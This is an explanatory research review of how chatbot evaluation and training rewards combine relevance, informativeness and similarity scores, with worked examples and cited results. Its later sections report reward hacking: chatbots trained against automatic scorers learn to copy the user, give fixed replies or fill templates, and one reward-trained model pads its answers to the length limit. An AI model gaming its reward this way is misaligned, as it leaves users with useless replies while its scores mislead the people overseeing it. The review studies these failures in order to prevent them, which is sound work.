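Current systems combine rewards in a weighted sum. *What to Edit Next* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in Alibaba's Qwen App that suggests further edits to a user's picture. During training, the model writes eight lists of suggestions for each picture. Five rewards cover users' clicks, valid formatting, closeness to the earlier model's writing, length and variety. The program standardizes each reward across the eight lists before weighting and adding them, so that rewards with large values don't dominate the total.

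It also adjusts two of the weights during training, raising the weight on length if suggestions become too long and the weight on variety if they become too alike. But no choice of weights could train for a quality that none of the rewards measured. The share of suggestions that didn't fit the picture, for example because they asked to change an object that wasn't there, rose from 3.0% before training to 3.7% after training on the five rewards. Adding a sixth reward for consistency with the picture brought it down to 0.9%.

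The program has to standardize each term before adding them, because standardizing only the total doesn't solve the problem. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two outputs and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. One output earns neither reward, while the other earns one in the first case and both in the second. Standardizing the total gives −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, so earning the second reward makes no difference. Standardizing each reward before adding gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case.

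A drawback of standardizing is that a reply's score then depends on which other replies are in the group. In the router example, removing the irrelevant ferry reply erases A's lead over B, and the two tie at equal weights. This happens because, with only two replies, each standardized term is 1 for one reply and −1 for the other, however large or small the original gap was.

Standardizing can also magnify trivial differences. If every reply in a group has a similarity between 0.50 and 0.51, those differences count as much as large differences in informativeness. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) subtracts each term's mean but divides all the terms by one shared number, because standardizing each term separately would also erase their relative scale.

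Scaling every term by the same number makes sense if the original scales are meaningful, as they may be when an engineer has chosen the size of each reward. The narrow range of raw BERTScores is mostly a product of the embedding model, so there is less reason to preserve it. An evaluator could instead standardize each term using its mean and standard deviation from a large fixed sample of replies. The terms would then be on comparable scales, and removing one reply from a group would not change the other replies' scores.

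### Multiplying instead of adding

Multiplying the terms favors replies that have both qualities and seems to avoid the need to choose weights, but it can still rank an irrelevant reply above a more relevant one. In the router example, *R* × *Q* is 0.45 for A (the helpful reply), 0.27 for C (the ferry reply) and 0.17 for B. C ranks above B because it is 4.5 times as informative, while B is only about 2.8 times as similar to the query.

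A developer can weight a product by using exponents, as in *R*ʷ*Q*¹⁻ʷ. The answers then rank correctly only if *w* is between about 0.60 and 0.75. Doubling every similarity score leaves the order unchanged, but adding a constant can alter it, which is the opposite of how a sum behaves. With the raw scores between 0.80 and 1, the simple product is 0.81 for A and 0.77 for C, a small difference given that one of them is about a ferry.

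A composite can also multiply only some of its terms. Phy, Zhao and Aizawa (2020), in *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, propose USL-H, which combines understandability (*U*), sensibleness (*V*, whether the reply makes sense in context) and likability (*L*, some further quality such as specificity):

$$S = \alpha_1 U + \alpha_2 V + \alpha_3 V L$$

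The weights α add up to 1. Specificity counts in full only if the reply makes sense, so a reply about a ferry that doesn't make sense would gain little from its details.

Applying the same idea to the router example gives *wR* + (1 − *w*)*RQ*, which ranks the answers correctly only when *w* is between about 0.16 and 0.46. That range is nearly three times as wide as the plain sum's, but equal weights fall just outside it, with B scoring 0.50 and A scoring 0.48. Multiplying informativeness by similarity makes it harder for C to beat B, but it also gives A less credit for its information, because A's similarity score is low.

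Phy and colleagues checked their formula against human ratings. Four volunteers rated 250 replies from people and chatbots, five for each of 50 lines of everyday conversation. When a reply made no sense in context, the volunteers gave it about the same overall rating whether or not it was specific. They preferred sensible but unspecific replies to both, which supports ranking B above C.

| Score | Correlation with overall ratings |
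|---|---|
| Sensibleness alone | 0.69 |
| Weighted sum of all three terms | 0.53 |
| USL-H, weighted | 0.70 |

Adding specificity as a separate term lowered the Pearson correlation from 0.69 to 0.53, but making the specificity term depend on sensibleness avoided this loss. That version's gain over sensibleness alone is too small to mean much with 250 replies, especially since the weights came from the same volunteers' ratings. The sensibleness score came from a model trained to predict the next utterance, and replacing it with a plain similarity score would probably give worse results.

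The likability term can be changed to suit the task. Phy and colleagues replaced specificity with a measure of emotional expression and used both versions to choose replies from the same chatbot. Asked which reply made more sense and showed more understanding of the speaker's feelings, people preferred the one chosen using emotional expression in 30 of 50 conversations and the one chosen using specificity in 4, with 16 ties. Relevance can therefore be combined with qualities other than informativeness, which is useful when, for example, someone has just lost a job and may not want the most informative reply.

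### Relevance as a pass mark

Similarity scores are better at spotting off-topic replies than at ranking on-topic ones, so a developer could use similarity only to discard replies below a cutoff, then rank the rest by informativeness alone. In the router example, any cutoff between 0.30 and 0.50 removes the ferry reply. A then ranks above B because its informativeness score is 0.9 and B's is 0.2, and B's extreme similarity to the query doesn't affect the ranking.

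A cutoff above 0.50 would remove the helpful reply and leave only the evasion. The safe range depends on the scale, and for the raw scores it is between 0.86 and 0.90. Some questions may have no safe range, because some helpful replies probably score lower than some off-topic ones, given the weak correlations on HUMOD. If the cutoff is too low, almost every reply passes.

It is also possible to keep the weighted sum and make one term conditional on the other. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe training rewards of this kind, in which one reward counts only when another reaches a threshold *t*. If informativeness depends on similarity in this way, the composite score becomes

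$$S = wR + (1-w)\,Q\,\mathbb{I}[R \ge t]$$

where 𝕀 is 1 if similarity reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. With a threshold of 0.4, the ferry reply loses its main advantage, and any weight below 0.68 gives the right order. If instead similarity counts only when informativeness is at least 0.5, A beats B at every weight, but so does the ferry reply. Each condition removes one of the two errors.

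Liu, Dong and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights are. They therefore recommend making the easier reward conditional on the harder one. In their tests on mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to a length limit, conditional rewards improved the priority goal more than a larger weight did. Similarity to the query is easy to raise by repeating the user's words, so a larger weight on informativeness may not prevent vague replies.

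### Choosing weights from human ratings

Rather than guess the weights, a developer can fit them to human judgments. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *MME-CRS*, did this for a competition to evaluate chatbots automatically. Their composite has five groups of terms, for fluency, relevance, topic coherence, engagement and specificity. For each quality that people had rated, they measured every term's correlation with the ratings on a sample of 300 dialogues and set negative correlations to zero. If ρₖ is the correlation for term *k*, its weight is

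$$w_k = \frac{\rho_k^{\,d}}{\sum_j \rho_j^{\,d}}$$

A larger exponent *d* gives more of the weight to the terms with the highest correlations. With correlations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 when *d* is 1, and 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05 when *d* is 2. The researchers averaged the weights over 14 collections of conversations and then applied the averages to five new collections.

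The composite won the competition with an average Spearman correlation of 31.04, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Equal weights would have given 27.55, so the fitted weights helped, but agreement with people remained modest. The best exponent was 2, while 1 and 3 gave 29.96 and 29.77.

Leaving out terms made some surprising differences:

| Terms left out | Average correlation |
|---|---|
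| None | 31.04 |
| Specificity | 30.96 |
| Relevance | 29.48 |
| Topic coherence | 27.78 |
| Relevance and topic coherence | 11.07 |

Relevance and topic coherence partly measure the same thing, so the composite still works if either one is removed, but not if both are. The formula sets each term's weight separately, so it doesn't account for this overlap. It also leaves out how much each term's scores vary, so a term's weight may differ a lot from its real influence.

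Specificity contributed almost nothing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain that many replies in the new collections were very specific but had little to do with the conversation. Like C, these replies get a high score from a specificity term. The ratings also covered appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance, with no separate question about specificity. Specificity may still matter when most replies are on-topic.

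In *Predictive Engagement*, Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2020) took the plain average of BERT-RUBER's relevance score and a new engagement score, produced by a neural network that predicts whether a reply would make the user want to continue the conversation. They compared this average with human ratings of 300 chatbot replies, most of them off-topic, and 300 human-written replies to the same queries.

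| Replies | Relevance alone | Engagement alone | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from a chatbot | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 300 from people | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| All 600 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

These are Spearman correlations. Relevance worked fairly well on the chatbot's replies, where the main task was to recognize nonsense, and engagement added little. People's replies were nearly all relevant, so relevance hardly distinguished them, and including it lowered the correlation from 0.52 to 0.39. The average was clearly best only for the mixture.

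In one example, someone says the wait won't be long because people rush their lunch, and the reply is "The line sure does move fast." The reply scored 0.82 for relevance and 0.11 for engagement. The average of the two, 0.47, was closer to the human rating of 0.33 than the relevance score alone was.

The best weight therefore depends on the kinds of mistakes the chatbot makes. Current chatbots rarely go off topic, so their replies are probably more like the human ones in this test, and a weight chosen for an older chatbot would overemphasize relevance. But the engagement score may have learned partly to recognize human writing, which would help it on the mixture. The researchers adapted it using 300 pairs, about half with replies from people, which were mostly engaging, and half with replies from a chatbot, which mostly weren't.

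Both studies used trained relevance scorers, so neither shows how well a weighted sum would work with plain cosine similarity between query and reply, which is usually a weaker measure of relevance.

### When the weight affects what the chatbot writes

A weight can also influence the chatbot's choice of words. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) did this with a chatbot that writes one word at a time. The program scored each possible next word by taking the logarithm of its probability and adding a weight times the cosine between the word's vector and a vector for the other person's last message. This balanced similarity against likelihood instead of informativeness.

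They asked the chatbot whether it often goes out for coffee and varied the weight:

| Weight | Similarity to the question | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.05 | "I am a musician." |
| 0 | −0.02 | "I do, when I am not playing the piano." |
| 5 | 0.40 | "I do, usually at starbucks." |
| 8 | 0.59 | "Not usually, especially when you drink latte." |
| 11 | 0.72 | "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." |

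A moderate weight improved this reply because Starbucks is both specific and related to coffee. At higher weights, the chatbot listed words related to drinks, and the similarity score kept rising as the reply got worse.

Crowdworkers then chatted with versions of the model and rated them from 1 to 4. More than 100 people rated each version.

| Weight | Average similarity | Engaging | Listens | Makes sense |
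|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.09 | 2.45 | 2.73 | 3.12 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 2.97 | 3.21 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.83 | 3.13 | 3.41 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.42 | 2.90 | 3.12 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.06 | 2.49 | 2.63 |

No weight on similarity did better than 0. Engagement and listening differed only slightly between weights of 0 and 5, but the drop in how often the replies made sense was clearer. Human replies in the same kind of conversation had an average similarity of only 0.17, close to the chatbot's without any extra weight. Weighting raised the chatbot's similarity to 0.44, well above the human level.

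See and colleagues had expected a weight of 5 to help because, in the 100 examples they looked at, this version was less likely to ignore the user. They suggest that it took more risks with rare words, but their figures conflict. In the text, they report that its word rarity rose from 0.178 to 0.197, but in a table they list 0.178 for both versions.

They also had to stop the chatbot from repeating the other person's phrases. Without this restriction, the extra weight led it to parrot the last message, as expected from the formula. Every version in the table includes the restriction, and the high weights might have done even worse without it.

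The same researchers varied a weight on word rarity, which they used as a proxy for specificity. The best setting was 4, which made the chatbot's words about as rare as those in human replies. Its engagement rating was 2.96, compared with 2.82 without the weight, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate test, though, crowdworkers found this version more interesting than the unweighted one in 75.5% of comparisons. Too much weight produced a different kind of bad reply. At 8, engagement fell to 2.39, and at 10 the chatbot answered a remark about studying law with a string of unrelated foreign words.

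A moderate weight on rarity also raised the average similarity to the other person's message, from 0.168 to 0.197. So although specificity and similarity conflict in the router example, they do not always. In small talk, "So you are a law student?" can be both more specific than "That sounds like a lot of fun!" and closer to what the other person said.

The chatbot was a small recurrent network from 2019, and the conversations were between strangers getting to know each other, so the best weights wouldn't carry over to a modern assistant. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did use BERTScore as one of four weighted rewards. They trained a model to watch a film clip and speak the next line as one of the characters. BERTScore compared that line with a reference line, and the other rewards covered the output's format,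 how well its description matched the video, and how useful its reasoning was. The program standardized each reward within a group of outputs before applying the weights.

The researchers settled on weights of 1.0 for format and BERTScore and 0.8 for the other two. An LLM judge gave the resulting model an average of 73.13 out of 100, compared with 69.79 before this stage of training. When they raised the BERTScore weight to 1.2 and set the others to 1.0, the average was 70.26, so most of the improvement disappeared. They suggest that the extra weight encouraged the model to match the surface of the reference line at the expense of understanding the scene.

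The drop is large for only a fifth more weight, and the main results come from a single training run, so part of the difference may be chance. The reward also compared each line with a reference rather than with what the other character had just said, so a model that merely repeated the other character's words would usually have got a low BERTScore, though it would have got a high query-reply score.

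## What does a model learn when it is trained to raise such a score?

A score that is rarely wrong can still be useful for measuring a chatbot. If the chatbot repeats the user's question once in a hundred replies, the undeserved high scores barely change its average. But training makes high-scoring kinds of replies more likely, so one that was rare at first can become the most common.

Suppose a chatbot answers the router question with reply A (specific and helpful) 90% of the time, reply B (generic but on-topic) 9% of the time and an exact echo of the question 1% of the time. Their *F*₁ scores were 0.50, 0.83 and 1. Many training methods include a penalty for moving away from the original model. If π₀(*y*) is the original probability of reply *y* and *r*(*y*) is its score, the best possible trade-off between score and penalty is

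$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

| | A | B | Echo | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.53 |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 0.82 |
| After training, β = 0.05 | 0.3% | 23% | 77% | 0.96 |

The average score nearly doubles while the helpful reply almost disappears. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing the task better. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes a case in which the reward was still rising at step 1,302 while accuracy fell. Only a test on held-out questions revealed the problem.

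Several models have improved when trained on similarity to a good answer, but with unlimited training, models may eventually learn to exploit the score. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of training with rewards, concludes that this eventually happens with any proxy measure used as a reward.

### Training a chatbot against automatic scorers

The closest experiment to training on query-reply similarity used scorers that take only the conversation and the reply as input, with no reference reply. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) looked for replies that such scorers overrate. They started with Blenderbot, one of the best chatbots available at the time. It wrote a reply to each conversation, a scorer rated the reply, and reinforcement learning adjusted the chatbot to raise the rating.

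Six scores were tested on three collections of conversations: DailyDialog, Empathetic Dialogues and PersonaChat. USR's retrieval score estimates whether a reply belongs to the conversation, its MLM score estimates how likely the reply's wording is, and its full score combines the two. ATT is trained to distinguish human replies from machine-written ones. MAUDE is another trained scorer, and BLM uses the likelihood that Blenderbot's language model assigns to the reply.

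Some of these scores had looked good in ordinary tests. USR's retrieval score had Spearman correlations between 0.52 and 0.61 with human ratings on the three collections, well above those of the cosines that Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz tested.

Training led the chatbot to one of three strategies. In 13 of the 18 combinations of score and collection, it learned to give what Deriu and colleagues class as a fixed reply, regardless of what the other person said. In three it copied the conversation, and in two it filled a template with words from the conversation.

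A chatbot trained to raise USR's retrieval score on DailyDialog learned to copy from the conversation. In one example, a patient said they had felt fine until an hour earlier, and the doctor asked about recent exercise. The chatbot repeated both almost word for word and scored 0.9986. A chatbot trained to raise MAUDE's score learned to give the same reply whatever the conversation: "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" This reply scored 0.9901 in a conversation about a business decision, where nobody had mentioned a car.

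The template for USR's full score on DailyDialog began "i'm not sure if i'd like to", continued with words copied from the conversation, and ended with a promise to let the other person know. In a conversation about choosing a PIN, the chatbot said it wasn't sure if it would like to change its PIN to a more convenient number. This response closely resembles reply B because it names the subject without committing to anything.

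The table shows average scores on DailyDialog. The "copy" column is for simply repeating the conversation, which Deriu and colleagues tested with every scorer.

| Scorer | Human reply | Copy | Strategy learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.998 (copying) |
| USR, MLM | 0.409 | 0.811 | 0.505 (fixed reply) |
| USR, full | 7.904 | 9.429 | 7.091 (template) |
| ATT | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.435 (fixed reply) |
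| MAUDE | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.985 (fixed reply) |
| BLM | 0.183 | 0.233 | 0.239 (fixed reply) |

ATT was the only scorer that resisted copying on all three collections, but on DailyDialog it gave a high score to a jumble of exclamation marks, asterisks and mild swearing. USR's full score was lower for the template than for human replies on both DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues. On PersonaChat, MAUDE also scored human replies (0.951) above the fixed reply (0.933).

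Training doesn't always find the highest-scoring strategy. Copying would have scored 0.811 on USR's MLM metric, but the chatbot learned a fixed reply that scored only 0.505. Once a model gives nearly the same reply every time, it rarely produces a different one that might score better. In one run that Deriu and colleagues plotted, the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92 while the share of conversations that got the same reply rose from 0 to 94%.

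Some of the human scores in the table may be unreliable. In the full results for DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, they are identical to one chatbot's on five of the six measures, which suggests a transcription error. PersonaChat doesn't have this problem, and there too a learned strategy or plain copying beat human replies on every measure except MAUDE.

Deriu and colleagues also designed the experiment to find the worst case. They trained the chatbot ten times for each combination and reported the strategy from the highest-scoring run. Their published algorithm has no penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. The label "fixed reply" also fits some results only loosely. With BLM on PersonaChat, the most common reply appeared in only about 1% of conversations, and the researchers classified that result by hand.

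### Would a plain cosine produce the same replies?

All six scores came from trained models, so the experiment doesn't directly show what happens with a raw cosine or with BERTScore between query and reply. There is stronger reason to expect copying with those formulas, since a cosine always gives an exact copy of the query the maximum score. A trained scorer may overrate copies because few or none of the wrong replies in its training data were copies, and a developer could add some.

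A trained scorer can give the same reply a nearly perfect score in every conversation, as MAUDE did. With cosine similarity between pooled vectors, the mean-direction proof shows that a fixed reply's average score can't exceed the length of the mean query vector, which is far below 1 for some embedding models. A chatbot trained on cosine similarity would therefore score higher by copying the user's message or using a template that repeats the user's words. It might still get stuck on a fixed reply if it found one early, particularly at a help desk where all the queries are alike.

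Developers would quickly notice if a chatbot repeated every question, and would probably block the copying, as See and colleagues did with theirs. The highest-scoring replies left would then be paraphrases of the question and vague remarks about its subject. These are harder to detect because each looks like an ordinary, slightly unhelpful reply.

A search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trained a model on plain query-reply similarity, so these predictions are untested. Recent work, such as Wang and colleagues' video role-playing system, instead rewards similarity to a reference answer. Repeating the question scores much lower under such a reward because the target is an answer. These experiments can show whether embedding similarity is precise enough to guide training, but not what happens when the target is the query.

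### Long answers and weak signals

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), Li, Chang and colleagues at the University of Maryland compared four rewards for open-ended writing. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, that could already follow instructions. The prompts asked for explanations, stories, strategies and other texts, and the reference answers averaged 185 words.

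Two of the rewards were BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The third was PrefBERT, a small model trained on human quality ratings to compare an answer with a reference. The fourth was GRM, a larger reward model that scores answers without a reference. All training used GRPO.

GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also rated the 3-billion-parameter models' answers to 150 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each one.

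| Reward | 1.5B model, GPT-4 rating | 3B model, GPT-4 rating | 3B model, human rating | 3B model, average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

Training on BERTScore reduced the share of the smaller model's answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or higher from 39% to 6.5%. GPT-4 rated the larger model slightly lower after training, while people rated it about the same. Small differences in the human ratings mean little, because PrefBERT's overall figure of 3.36 is lower than its figure for each of the three sets of prompts, which is impossible if it is their average.

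GRM shows that a reward trained on human preferences can fail too. The model trained to raise that reward learned to write until it reached the length limit. GPT-4 rated these long responses favorably, but people did not.

Li and colleagues describe the answers from the BERTScore and ROUGE-L models as generic. When asked to sort three AI technologies into categories, these models tended to define machine learning instead. An earlier draft of the same work, *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization* by Liang, Li and colleagues, also reports that the models often listed vague points or reworded the prompt without giving details.

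That sounds like reply B, but the reward compared each answer with a reference, so rewording the prompt would have done little to raise it. Neither version counts generic answers before and after training, so the reward may have made the models vaguer or only failed to make them more specific.

Li and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak, because the rewards changed little during training. A narrow range can't be the whole explanation, since GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group, which magnifies small differences. It matters more whether the rewards rank the answers correctly. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the instructions asked for a 66-word petition. A 688-word response had a BERTScore of 0.82 and a human rating of 1, while a 58-word response had a BERTScore of 0.80 and a human rating of 4. In a group of these two, GRPO would have reinforced the 688-word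 response.

### Where rewards based on references have worked

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) got much better results from rewards of this kind in *BLEUBERI*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the 1,000 prompts where its first attempts were least like the references. Training with BERTScore and five references per prompt raised the model's average score on four instruction-following tests from 34.3 to 44.2. Training with BLEU and one reference raised it to 45.3, and training with a reward model based on human preferences raised it to 44.1. An LLM judge graded all the tests.

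Training can improve a model even when the reward is meaningless, so Chang and colleagues also tried random rewards. With these, the same model reached only 35.3, on a larger set of 5,000 prompts, which suggests that most of the gain came from the references.

The starting model probably explains much of the difference from Li and colleagues' results. Chang and colleagues began with a model that had not been trained as an assistant. In one example, it answered a request for headlines with an unrelated programming exercise that included some Korean. Training such a model to match almost any competent reference would improve it. The developers' own fully trained assistant version scored 51.2, still well above the model trained on BERTScore. Li and colleagues started with models already trained as assistants, where progress depends on distinguishing good answers from slightly better ones. In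 evaluation, too, similarity scores were better at identifying bad replies than at ranking good ones. The two experiments also used different prompts, references and model sizes, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

The quality and length of the reference also matter. Training with BLEU as the reward and a single reference from another language model gave an average of 42.4 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the references. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, the average was 34.6, almost no improvement. Gemini's references tended to be very long, so the trained model had little chance of matching them.

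Some new habits don't come from the reward. After training on BLEU, the 7-billion-parameter model opened 27% of its responses with "Certainly!", although the word appeared in fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues suspect that training amplified a tendency the model already had.

Similarity rewards have also worked when other rewards check the facts. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a model to explain the answers to questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams. They compared each explanation with a tutor's, using the cosine between sentence embeddings, and gave separate rewards for choosing the correct answer and for using the right format. They also subtracted the explanation's similarity to an average vector for the dataset:

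$$R_{\text{sim}} = 4\left[\cos(\mathbf{v}_{\text{gen}},\mathbf{v}_{\text{tutor}}) - \cos(\mathbf{v}_{\text{gen}},\mathbf{v}_{\text{avg}})\right]$$

They did this because all the explanations had high cosines with one another. The subtraction also removes the advantage of a bland explanation, because one that lay exactly along the average direction would have a second cosine of 1 and a reward of at most 0.

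Three LLM judges compared explanations from the different models. The model trained on similarity had an Elo rating of 1554, compared with 1507 for the model trained on ROUGE-L and 1467 for the baseline. Its lead over the baseline corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. The model trained with an LLM judge as the reward reached only 1481. No people rated the explanations, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of subtracting the average.

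Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, found a more specific weakness. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about Thai law, rewarding them for citing the right sections. They also rewarded the answer itself, using either its embedding similarity to a reference or an LLM judge's ratings of coverage and contradiction. GPT-4o then graded the answers on a test of corporate and commercial law.

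| Qwen2.5-7B | Coverage of the reference | Consistency with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Trained with LLM judge | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Trained with similarity | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The other two models showed the same trade-off. When trained with the similarity reward, they covered more of the reference's points but contradicted it more often than when trained with the judge. This fits BERTScore's trouble with translations that replaced Monday with Tuesday, because a sentence that gets one legal condition wrong can still have an embedding very close to that of the correct sentence.

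A cutoff can keep training from rewarding poor matches. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) describes a reward that is zero unless the output's cosine similarity with the reference exceeds a threshold. The threshold is roughly the level the model reached in earlier fine-tuning, so only outputs that improve on that level are rewarded. The paper reports that models can learn less widely used languages this way without losing other abilities.

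Matching a reference can even make replies more specific. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write what a particular person would say next in a conversation. They rewarded one version for matching the content of the person's real reply, using an LLM instead of an embedding to judge the similarity. An LLM judge rated this version's replies as closer in content to the real ones and more specific to the conversation than the starting model's replies. The ratings for sounding like the real person did not improve significantly.

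### Length and repetition

The choice between recall and *F*₁ also affects what a model learns. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques of answers, rewarding it for matching human critiques. When the reward used recall, the model wrote far too many critiques, because each one was another chance to match a human point and recall does not penalize critiques that match nothing. The training reward rose while benchmark results got worse.

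Even after the switch to *F*₁, the model began repeating identical critiques in long training runs, and its responses became extremely long. The switch should have prevented this, because precision falls when a critique matches nothing. A language model measured similarity, and the researchers had to tell it to check for repeated arguments first.

BERTScore doesn't penalize repetition either, because several tokens can match the same token. A reply that asks "How do I reset the password on my router?" twice would still have a precision and recall close to 1 against the original question. Training a model to raise query-reply similarity could therefore produce long, repetitive replies as well as vague ones.

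A similar problem arises in training AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's retries and routine navigation steps can closely match steps in a successful attempt without making any progress. Its method gives credit for each step of the successful attempt at most once, and only in order, so an agent gains nothing by repeating a credited step.

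## Can the score be repaired, or should it be replaced?

A repair has to lower the scores of replies that repeat the question without lowering the scores of replies that answer it. The options range from reweighting a few words to having a large language model do all the scoring. Most of the smaller changes help against reply D ("I'm not sure, it depends"), which has no content. They help much less against reply B, which names the router and the password but doesn't explain how to reset anything.

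### Giving common words less weight

The easiest repair is to ignore function words such as "the" and "on", a step called stopword removal. The router question has nine words, six of them function words. Suppose each of those six has a match of 0.70 in any ordinary sentence, while "reset", "password" and "router" keep their matches from the earlier example.

| Reply | Recall, all words | Recall, content words only |
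|---|---|---|
| A, specific helpful | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| B, generic on-topic | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| C, specific off-topic | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Removing the function words triples A's lead over C, from 0.10 to 0.30, as intended. It also triples B's lead over A, from about 0.12 to 0.35. The function words had been hiding part of the fault by giving every reply some of the same credit.

Idf weighting also raises the weight of rare words. If half of all queries contain "the" and one in a thousand contains "router", then "router" counts ten times as much as "the". That makes sense in a search engine, where a document containing the rare word is probably about the right subject. But in a chat, the user has just supplied the rare word, and the chatbot can simply repeat it. At a router help desk, where "router" is common, B would lose its credit for that word but keep its credit for "reset" and "password".

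### Subtracting the average similarity

Some replies are fairly close to every query. An evaluator can correct for this by measuring a reply's similarity to many unrelated queries and subtracting the average:

$$S_{\text{adj}}(q,r) = \cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{r}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\mathbf{q}_i,\mathbf{r})$$

With vectors of length 1, this equals **r** · (**q** − **μ**), where **μ** is the mean of the query vectors. A chatbot that gives the same reply to all *N* queries now averages **r** · (**μ** − **μ**), which is exactly 0 for any reply, so pointing a stock reply along the mean direction no longer raises its average score. This correction resembles mutual-information objectives, which penalize a reply for being likely regardless of what the user asked.

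In the table below, all the similarities are invented, and the embedding model places D close to the mean.

| Reply | Similarity to the router question | Average similarity to unrelated queries | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, specific helpful | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B, generic on-topic | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| C, specific off-topic | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| D, content-free | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

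Before the subtraction, D outscored A. Afterwards D comes last, but B is still well ahead, because a reply about router passwords isn't close to questions about tax or pasta.

The adjusted score can favor topic words even more strongly than the plain cosine does. The two queries from the earlier proof, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), have a mean of (0.6, 0). The best stock reply, (1, 0), scores 0.6 on both queries under the plain cosine and 0 under the adjusted score. An exact echo of the first query has an adjusted score of 1 − 0.36, or 0.64. But the vector (0, 1), which contains only what sets the first query apart from the second, scores 0.8, so the ideal reply under this score is a list of the query's most distinctive words.

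If the comparison queries all come from the router help desk, the subtraction also removes the credit for mentioning routers, so a stock remark about router trouble loses most of its advantage. Reply B would lose less because it also mentions the password.

### Hiding the topic words

Shomee and colleagues add a step to the Ragas method of generating questions from the answer. A model first replaces topic words in the answer with placeholders, so that "electrical grid" becomes INFRASTRUCTURE. The model then writes its questions from the masked answer, and their program compares these with the user's question, as in Ragas.

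This ought to lower reply B's score. With "reset", "router" and "password" hidden, it contains only the claim that there are many ways to do something to a device. Reply A contains none of those words, so it would lose nothing, and a model could still infer from the recessed button that somebody wanted to reset a device.

The results are less encouraging. Shomee and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 answer 1,412 questions about how hazards such as wildfires and ice storms affect infrastructure. GPT-4o's answers were more specific. Gemini's changed less when the researchers switched the hazard or the location in the question, which they read as a likely sign of generic answers. Yet masking did not put GPT-4o clearly ahead on relevance:

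| Answers from | Masked relevance, GPT-4o as evaluator | Masked relevance, Qwen3-8B as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

The questions may be partly responsible. The researchers built them from templates, such as one asking what strategies a given profession should consider to make a type of infrastructure more resilient. A bland list of strategies still matches that template after a program has hidden every topic word. The main results don't compare masked and unmasked scores, so they don't show how much difference masking made.

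Human ratings don't settle the question either, because it is hard to validate any score against raters who agree so little. Two annotators rated each of 50 answers for relevance on a scale from 1 to 10, and the Spearman correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. The automatic score's correlation with the human ratings was 0.33 with GPT-4o as evaluator and 0.32 with Qwen3-8B.

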